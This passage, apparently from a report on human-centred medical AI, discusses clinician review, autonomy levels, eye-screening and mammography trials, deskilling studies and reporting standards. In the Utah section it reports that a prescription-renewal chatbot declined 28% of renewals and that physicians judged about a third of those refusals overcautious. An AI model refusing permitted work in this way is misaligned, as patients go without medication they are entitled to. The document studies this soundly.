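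The reply is right about the interface. A drafter can require a summative evaluation of whether radiologists can use the X-ray software safely, and ask for the report, without inventing a new test. But people do not always carry out the steps. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, another scoping review, found that none of its included studies had used a structured usability evaluation. Wekenborg and colleagues add that most of the principles behind usability engineering predate medical AI, and that the tests focus on laboratories, where no patients are waiting. A radiologist who enlarges every film in a test session may not do so on a busy Friday evening.

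The standard also covers usability only as it relates to safety. Testing to it can show that a radiologist can read and correct the software's label, but it has no step for discovering that the report will then sit in an inbox for nine days, or for deciding whether the hospital should have spent the money on something else. The drafter has to rely on the less standardised methods for those questions. Since nobody has shown that one of these methods works better than another, there is little reason to prescribe workshops or personas in a contract. It makes more sense to require that family doctors, booking clerks and patients who have had bedside X-rays each try the service before launch, and that the hospital fix or answer every problem they find.

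## Deciding whether a clinician must review every output

At three minutes a film, the radiologists in the invented hospital would spend 500 hours a year reviewing chest X-rays, 95% of which would show nothing significant. The hospital should ask whether every film needs review before it writes that requirement into a contract. Some medical AI already works without a clinician checking each case. These systems are a harder test of whether AI can be human-centred with nobody in the loop than an implanted defibrillator is. Nobody could approve a shock in time, but a clinician could check a retinal photograph or a request for more blood pressure tablets if patients were willing to wait and the clinic had the staff.

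### How much the software does by itself

The AMA maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill for their work. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording those codes, sorts medical AI into three classes, which the association revised in May 2026:

- **Assistive** software provides relevant data but no score, category or conclusion, and a clinician has to interpret it. An example might be software that outlines shadows on an X-ray.
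- **Augmentative** software produces a score or category that contributes to the patient's care, such as a melanoma risk of 7 out of 10, but doesn't interpret it.
- **Autonomous** software reaches a conclusion without a clinician's involvement at the time. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician decides whether to follow the recommendation. At Level II it must give someone a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III it starts managing the patient automatically and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

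Level I software can therefore be human-in-the-loop in the approval sense, even though the AMA calls it autonomous. Level II resembles the mammogram report that goes out after thirty seconds unless the radiologist objects, and Level III is human-on-the-loop. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* uses "autonomous" more strictly, to mean that the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight. Buyers should ask which level a maker means by "autonomous".

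The AMA's classes do not reflect how much harm a mistake could do, so software that recommends a wart cream and software that recommends chemotherapy could both be Level I. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, adds potential harm as a second dimension. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy, and comments closed on 19 October.

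One axis of FDA's grid is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the steps as giving non-directive information, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The consultancy Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high, although it is also only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

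The grid is meant for generative AI, but it can also help compare other kinds. The FDA has not placed the three tools in this table, so their positions are approximate.

| Tool | What it does | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software that screens for diabetic eye disease in a family doctor's clinic | Directs an action: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or repeat the test in a year | Moderate to severe: the patient may lose sight, though next year's test offers another chance |
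| Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist | Gives information that directs people to do nothing more | Severe if the film shows a tumour |
| A chatbot that renews prescriptions without a physician | Acts autonomously: the order goes straight to the pharmacy | Limited to severe, depending on the drug and on what has changed in the patient's health |

On the first axis, the chatbot looks riskiest because it is the only one that acts. But a family doctor who receives the eye result probably can't read a retinal photograph well enough to dispute it, so the result may determine what happens next as firmly as an action would. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has raised questions about tools for generalists and is considering whether tools carry more risk when their users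 are patients, who may be less able to judge an output. Innolitics adds that, in FDA's view, telling users to talk to their doctor doesn't make an output less directive.

A hospital can't use the grid to look up whether it needs a reviewer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA does not specify how much scrutiny each region would call for. Supervision also helps determine a tool's position on the grid. Adding a clinician moves the chatbot down a step because the clinician is assumed to catch some of its mistakes, and the hospital would have to test that assumption.

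### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can usually save sight. But Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, noted that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. They tested IDx-DR, software that reads retinal photographs and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. They then compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had wider photographs and detailed retinal scans.

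Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software missed 25 of them and raised 65 false alarms among the other 621. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. At least one author was affiliated with IDx, which made the software. The FDA authorised it in 2018, the first time the agency had allowed a diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician also interpreting the image.

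An error rate of 25 in 198 is a weaker argument for review than it may seem, because Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. A specialist's accuracy also does not help patients who never see one.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, that tested the effect on attendance. The trial recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had the AI exam during a visit to the diabetes clinic, and the other received a referral to an eye care provider and some education about why it mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The software flagged 25 people,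 and 16 of them (64%) went on to see an eye care provider.

The 100% is less surprising given that those participants had already agreed to take part and were in the clinic. Many of the 25 positive results were also false alarms. A specialist who reviewed the images put the software's specificity at 78.9%, which implies about 15 false alarms and 10 real cases if the review covered all 81 people. The FDA had not cleared the software for this age group.

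Still, the gain in attendance probably outweighs the software's errors. If 22 of 100 young people with undiagnosed eye disease act on an ordinary referral, and the specialist misses nothing, the specialist finds 22 cases. The software would examine all 100 and flag about 86, going by an earlier study of young people that Wolf and colleagues cite. If 64% of those attend a follow-up, 55 reach a specialist. The software misses 14 people, far fewer than the 78 who don't act on an ordinary referral. The calculation assumes that people with disease are as likely to attend as anyone else, so the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures.

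None of this proves that the clinic had to remove the human reader, because staff could take the same photographs at the same visit and send them to a human grader elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the software with remote grading but compared it with ordinary referral, the standard of care, partly because nobody had validated remote grading networks against patients' outcomes. They recommend that future studies compare the software with remote grading.

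Mathenge and colleagues ran a trial in Rwanda with 275 people whom AI had identified as needing a referral. They randomly assigned half to hear the result immediately and half to hear it after human grading, which took three to five days. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. If slower results reduced attendance by the same proportion in the example above, 42 of the 100 young people would reach a specialist with human grading. Taking the photographs at an ordinary appointment would then account for 20 of the 33 extra patients, and the immediate answer for the other 13. If the clinic could find a human grader who replied within minutes, those 13 might also reach a specialist.

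*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes the Rwandan trial and pools it with ACCESS and four other studies. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements, with a plausible range of 1.18 to 3.03. Leigh and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely. Some clinics had also introduced reminders or scheduling calls with the software, and the researchers attribute the benefit to the redesigned pathway as well as the technology.

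Newer software is somewhat more accurate. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph per eye, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Its sensitivity was 92% to 93% and its specificity 89% to 94%. Several of the authors work for the maker, and 317 people who took part in two of the studies are counted twice in the total of more than 1,200 patients. The authors also write that the two earlier autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of American eye screenings, partly because taking the photographs can be slow and some patients need drops to widen the pupil. This claim comes from a competitor, but if it is even roughly right, removing the specialist did not by itself give many people access to screening.

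Of the cases here, eye screening has the best claim to be human-centred without a human in the loop. It addresses a real problem for patients, gives them an answer before they go home and refers those with a positive result to a person. Its weak point is follow-up, which nine of the 25 young people with a positive result in ACCESS did not complete. Those nine were more likely than the other 16 to be Black and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, though the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

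### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Oxipit's ChestLink software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and leaves all other films to radiologists. How safe this is depends largely on the confidence threshold set for reporting a film without a radiologist.

If the invented hospital's tool released every film it labelled normal, radiologists would save up to 477 hours a year, but 50 patients with a significant abnormality would get a false all-clear. If it released only the 3,000 films on which it was most confident, and two of these showed an abnormality, radiologists would save 150 hours and two patients would get a false all-clear. To judge that result fairly, the hospital should compare it with how radiologists would have read the same films. If they would have missed one of the two abnormalities anyway, reviewing the 3,000 films would take 150 hours and help one patient.

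These patients benefit less directly than those in eye screening, because they have already had their X-ray. In the invented hospital, most of their wait also comes after the report leaves radiology. The saved hours help patients only if the hospital uses them for work patients need, such as reading the abnormal films sooner or calling people who have missed a scan. If the hospital cuts radiologists' hours instead, the system may save money safely without being human-centred in any useful sense.

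### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot of "autonomous AI" that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). According to the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Doctronic's chatbot can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The commentary gives the shortage of clinicians and the cost of visits as reasons for the pilot. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

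According to Medical Economics (2026), the chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient has been taking the drug. It checks for interactions and other warning signs, then either sends the order to a pharmacy or passes the case to a clinician. Physicians must review the first 250 renewal decisions in each class of drug before the chatbot can handle that class alone.

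The pilot had not reached that stage when the state published its status report, about three months after the launch. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. The pilot was known for autonomy but was still human-in-the-loop at that point. The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated disagreements between the chatbot and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported alarm about the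 programme among doctors, lawyers and public health experts.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, at least one of two reviewing physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the other physician objected. The chatbot declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. The company said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients who are waiting for their tablets, but the earlier reviews would be of a slightly different system from the one in use.

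Even without such changes, 250 reviews can't rule out rare errors. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of renewals reviewed, so it would take about 3,000 renewals without a dangerous error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Reviewing 250 renewals may be plenty for a mild skin cream, but it probably isn't enough for a drug that can damage the kidneys.

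### What a reviewing clinician can add

A clinician's review is most useful when the clinician has information that the software lacks. In Utah, physicians judged the renewals on information that the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the physician was no more likely to detect it than the chatbot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether renewals should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. A hospital that keeps clinician review because the software's data lack context should make sure the reviewer has access to more information than the software does.

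A clinician may also notice problems that the software isn't meant to detect. In the 2018 eye study, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of these six would have had glaucoma. The software was meant to detect a different disease, but an eye specialist might well have spotted the sign. People who would otherwise have seen a specialist are the most likely to lose this extra check.

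Dignity is harder to measure. For the *Research Engagement Report* of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, the charity National Voices held workshops with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with learning disabilities. The carers considered human judgement essential because AI may miss emotional context. People with learning disabilities wanted firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. Across the groups, participants wanted to be able to opt out and to speak to a person. A radiologist who signs a report in another building does little to give patients someone to speak to. A hospital might do better by letting software report the normal films and having a nurse available to explain results.

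People may also want to know who will be held responsible for a mistake. This need not be a reviewing clinician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of the first autonomous eye system accepts contractual liability for it, though such arrangements are unusual. Unless someone has clearly accepted responsibility, a hospital has good reason to keep a clinician involved, provided the clinician has the time and authority to do more than take the blame.

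### When patients ask for human oversight

A team that follows human-centred design will ask patients how they want the system to work, and patients may ask for a clinician to be involved. In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, a British charity, and the research company Ipsos held workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where 78 members of the public discussed how Britain should regulate AI in health care. Their views informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. According to the Commission's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the participants' principles made accuracy the top priority and human oversight "a critical condition" for using AI.

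Ipsos's *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that workshop participants valued speed only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, and cared most about oversight in higher-risk uses such as diagnosis. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), which combined the workshops with polling, also found that support for AI depended on strong safeguards.

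These findings make it harder to use human-centred AI as an argument for removing review. A hospital that invites patients to help shape a service can't then ignore what they say because review is expensive. A human-centred process can therefore lead to a human in the loop, even though human-centred AI doesn't require one.

But the participants asked for oversight, which can mean less than having a clinician approve every result. They accepted lighter rules for administrative tools as long as robust oversight remained for all uses, and they probably did not want a clinician to approve every appointment reminder. The 78 participants were also discussing AI in general, and someone who has put off an eye exam for three years may answer differently. In ACCESS, 85% of those who had the AI exam said they would probably choose it again, while 57% said they would probably choose an exam by an eye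 care provider. But they had volunteered for a trial of the software, so they may have been keener on it than most people.

A hospital should therefore ask the people who would use the particular service, and give them the numbers. For the X-ray tool, it could ask whether they would accept two missed abnormalities in 3,000 films if the radiologists spent the 150 hours on patients with abnormal results. Those who still wanted a radiologist to read their film could use the opt-out in the human-centred specification.

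### Removing review in stages

The hospital doesn't have to decide everything before launch. In September 2026, the National Commission recommended that Britain authorise new AI models in stages. A model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if it performed well in use. The government has not yet formally responded. Utah's three phases are similar, and the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including having clinicians review samples.

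Staging works only if moving to the next stage depends on results rather than on how much time has passed. The invented hospital could have radiologists read every film for the first year without seeing the software's label, then compare their readings with the labels. If no more than two of the 3,000 most confident labels were misses, and patients had agreed to the arrangement, the hospital could stop reviewing those films and keep reviewing the other 7,000. It would also need to write down what would restart full review, such as a software update or a new X-ray machine.

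Checking a sample after that takes little time but is unlikely to catch rare errors. Reading 5% of the released films would mean 150 films a year, or seven and a half hours of a radiologist's time. If two of the 3,000 were wrongly released, the sample would include a miss about once every ten years. It would show a sudden, large drop in accuracy, but to find individual misses the hospital would have to review the earlier films of patients later found to have a tumour.

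## Assessing effects on patients, staff and the care pathway

A test of how well a dermatologist corrects the skin-lesion software covers only the photographs that reach the dermatologist. Suppose 100 people in the district have a melanoma and 20 of them give up on uploading a photograph. If the dermatologist and the software together find 85% of the other 80 melanomas, they find 68. If eight of those 68 patients then miss their appointment, only 60 of the original 100 get treatment, although the test would show 85% detection.

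A human-centred assessment starts with everyone the service is for and follows them to the end of the care pathway. It also covers the staff. For the skin-lesion service, it might look like this:

| Effect | Indicator | Study design |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes | Melanomas that doctors diagnose at a late stage, per 100,000 residents | Randomly assign family doctors' practices to the new service or the old route, and follow patients through the cancer registry |
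| Access | Share of people with a suspicious mole who get a dermatologist's decision within two weeks, including those who never upload a photograph | Introduce the service practice by practice in random order, and compare practices that have it with those still waiting |
| Differences between groups | The same two figures by age, skin tone and first language | Plan the comparison in advance and recruit enough people from the smaller groups |
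| Workload | Staff hours per patient from referral to result, including help with uploads | Time a sample of cases before and after launch, in this clinic and in one without the software |
| Staff skill | Share of melanomas that dermatologists find without the software | Test them on stored photographs with known diagnoses before launch and every six months, alongside dermatologists who don't use it |
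| Understanding and contesting | Share of patients who can explain what their letter means and how to ask for a second look; share of those requests that a dermatologist answers within a week | Randomly send two versions of the letter and interview a sample of recipients |

Comparing figures from before and after the launch is usually cheapest, but the effects of a public skin cancer campaign in the same month could be mistaken for effects of the software. Introducing the service to practices in random order avoids most of this problem, because the campaign also reaches practices still waiting for the service.

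### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way of using AI to choose which mammograms need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

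1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. They first read the images without further help, and then, for scores of 8 to 10, with marks that the software had placed on suspicious areas.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
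5. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

About 92% of the examinations in this group scored 1 to 9, so only one radiologist read each of them. Including the meetings, the group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported almost the same reduction for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

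| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening met their criterion, but the result did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

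The improvement in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at screening or in the interval. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, so screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found in the interval. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, most of the extra ones must be cancers that would otherwise have been found in a later screening round or afterwards, or that would never have caused any trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment.

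Lång and colleagues were concerned about overdiagnosis because the AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Over the whole trial, there were 68 in the AI group and 45 in the standard group. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of this increase was in high-grade in situ cancers, which are more dangerous, and none was in the lowest grade. Most of the extra cancers overall were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took this as a sign of real benefit. That seems the likelier reading, but the next screening rounds should provide better evidence, because women from the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

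The trial changed how many radiologists read an image, what they knew beforehand and when they should recall a woman, so a test of one radiologist with and without the software could not have produced these results. Lång and colleagues hoped to use the bias that a risk score creates. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the software.

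Testing a whole pathway does not show which part of it worked. A hospital that buys the software for its marks but keeps two readers for every image therefore cannot assume it will match the trial's 29% increase in cancers found.

MASAI kept a human in the loop, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the interim analysis, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. But radiologists also considered symptoms that women reported, such as a lump, which accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that stopped reading low-risk images would need another way to deal with these symptoms.

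MASAI covers some rows of the table above much better than others. It measured patient outcomes and found higher sensitivity across age groups and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. They estimated that the software saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, but they calculated this from the number of readings and did not time them. All the readings were done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

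### Do doctors lose skill?

A colonoscopy study from Poland is the best-known evidence that working with AI may weaken doctors' own skills. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one, and doctors with a higher rate prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

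In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

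This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to settle the question.

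Another result from the study makes loss of skill a less certain explanation. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, however, AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A simpler explanation may be that the patients or the pace of work changed, which lowered detection both with and without AI.

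Their suggestion also matters for MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If using the software had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, since the standard group's detection rate was about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as in the screening programme before the trial.

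In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from what they called skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, doctors with a reliable tool get less practice at the task it performs and focus more on other tasks, such as inspecting folds of the bowel that are easy to overlook. They argued that this becomes unsafe when a hospital does not preserve the skills doctors need if the AI fails or misleads them. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

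Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study provides little evidence about trainees.

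The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI, although the centre used AI in half of its rooms. But the doctors' growing experience over those three years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

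A hospital has good reason to check whether its radiologists have lost skill, but it shouldn't assume that they have. The invented X-ray hospital already plans to work without its software for half a day twice a year, but that is too little time to detect a loss of skill. In four hours, at 20 films an hour, a radiologist would read 80 films, of which only about four would show a significant abnormality. A set of 100 stored films, half of them abnormal, would be a much better test and would take five hours at the same rate.

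### What patients fear

Trials like these measure effects researchers have thought of in advance, but interviews can reveal others. Beverley Townsend and colleagues interviewed 20 people in Britain in late 2024 for *Cautious optimism*, published in Frontiers in Digital Health in 2025. They chose people at risk of unequal treatment, and 17 of the 20 said they belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. As an example, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype they had helped to develop. It questions patients in an emergency department, measures their vital signs and suggests next steps for a clinician to approve, change or reject.

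All 20 participants named at least three possible harms. Fifteen were concerned about unequal access, 11 about bias and discrimination, and 11 about accuracy. Participants mentioned small print, touchscreens, the cost of a smartphone and systems that might not recognise accented speech. An identical twin, whose face already unlocked his brother's phone, worried that the system would bring up the wrong medical record.

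Several participants feared that AI would not believe them. One had felt that doctors did not believe them because they were young, and another expected the system to dismiss what they said because of their accent and limited English. But one woman, whose symptoms family doctors had sometimes not taken seriously, thought AI might correct this if developers kept human prejudice out of it. Participants also wanted to know when AI was involved in their care, and some worried about how they could challenge a decision.

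DAISY has a human in the loop, but a clinician who approves its suggestions may not know that it got the patient's words wrong. One participant proposed a summary page on which patients could check their answers. A hospital could adopt this and count how often patients correct the page, by first language and disability. If people with a strong accent correct it three times as often as others, the system probably recognises their speech less accurately. The hospital could also record how many patients ask for a reassessment, how long they wait and how often the result changes. There may be few requests only because patients don't know they can ask, so the table pairs this indicator with a test of whether they understood the letter.

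The interviews can't show how common these fears are or how often the harms occur, because the sample was small and the researchers chose it for variety. They also asked directly about harm, so it is not surprising that everyone named some. Most participants still trusted medical AI at least sometimes or with reservations, and four did not trust it. The study is most useful for deciding what to measure.

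### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

Researchers who follow the DECIDE-AI or CONSORT-AI reporting standards are expected to describe users and workflow. DECIDE-AI is for early studies, in which clinicians first use a system with real patients on a small scale. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it was developed through a consensus process with 151 experts and focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. CONSORT-AI is for reports of full trials, and its companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, is for the plans researchers write beforehand.

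DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces one that says researchers should describe the intended users, how the system will fit into the care pathway and what effect they expect it to have, including on patients' outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that researchers following CONSORT-AI should report how people and the AI interact, what skills users need and what happened when the system made errors. For the X-ray tool, a report that followed both guidelines would state whether the radiologists were specialists or trainees, when they saw the label and what they did when it was wrong.

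Researchers often leave out information about users, errors and fairness. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* checked six clinical evaluations against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline and found that they typically reported 3.5 of its 17 items. Only one described its users. None reported whether the AI, the equipment or the users had caused any errors, and none described a way of assessing fairness.

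Six studies from one field can't show how many of the AI devices on sale have been tested with users or in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from a planned start. A buyer should ask about the particular product, and could use the DECIDE-AI items as a list of questions. The answers won't give a pass or fail, because both standards concern what researchers report, and a study that describes its users fully may still find that they disliked the system.

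### Time, cost and the pass mark

A manufacturer could object that assessing all these effects takes too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result almost five years later. By then, there was a newer version of what appears to be the same software. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version used in the trial. A hospital that installs the newer version would therefore send different women to double reading.

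Even 106,000 women were too few to show whether AI reduces interval cancers, the question that matters most to patients. If AI reduces them by 12%, a trial would need nearly 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of showing it. Researchers often measure outcomes that can be seen sooner instead, which can mislead. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy* reports that AI helps doctors find more adenomas but also leads them to remove between 11% and 39% more harmless growths, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

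It is also hard to decide which results count as a pass. If the skin-lesion service halves the wait for most patients but loses some of those over 75, no formula determines whether it has passed. MASAI shows that researchers can set a limit in advance, but that doing so requires a value judgement. Accepting up to 20% more interval cancers would have meant about 19 more in a group of 53,000 women, in exchange for far less work for radiologists. Some women might think that fair in a country short of radiologists, and others would not. Researchers carrying out a human-centred assessment should ask them before the trial starts.

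These are good reasons not to demand a trial like MASAI for every product. One participant in *Cautious optimism* said that regulation should also vary, because some applications are far riskier than others. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends moving from tests on past data to a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients without influencing their care, then to a small study with clinicians and finally to a randomised trial. A hospital could stop earlier when little is at stake. For software that drafts appointment reminders, it might be enough to have 20 patients read the drafts and to count missed appointments for three months. Software that releases chest X-rays without a radiologist needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could delay cancer treatment.

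Smaller projects can still cover users and workflow. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes a tool for managing warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, in clinics with few resources. The tool follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, but its developers used parts of DECIDE-AI anyway. They mapped the gaps in existing care before defining the tool, and their assessment included usability, human factors and safety.

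Randomisation can also take less work than people expect. In MASAI, the image archive assigned women to groups automatically, only 127 of 80,160 opted out, and the researchers used the regional cancer registry to identify cancers. A hospital about to install software could randomise too, by switching it on in randomly chosen weeks. This would work for measuring waiting times and workload, but not slow effects such as loss of skill, which would carry over into the weeks without the software.

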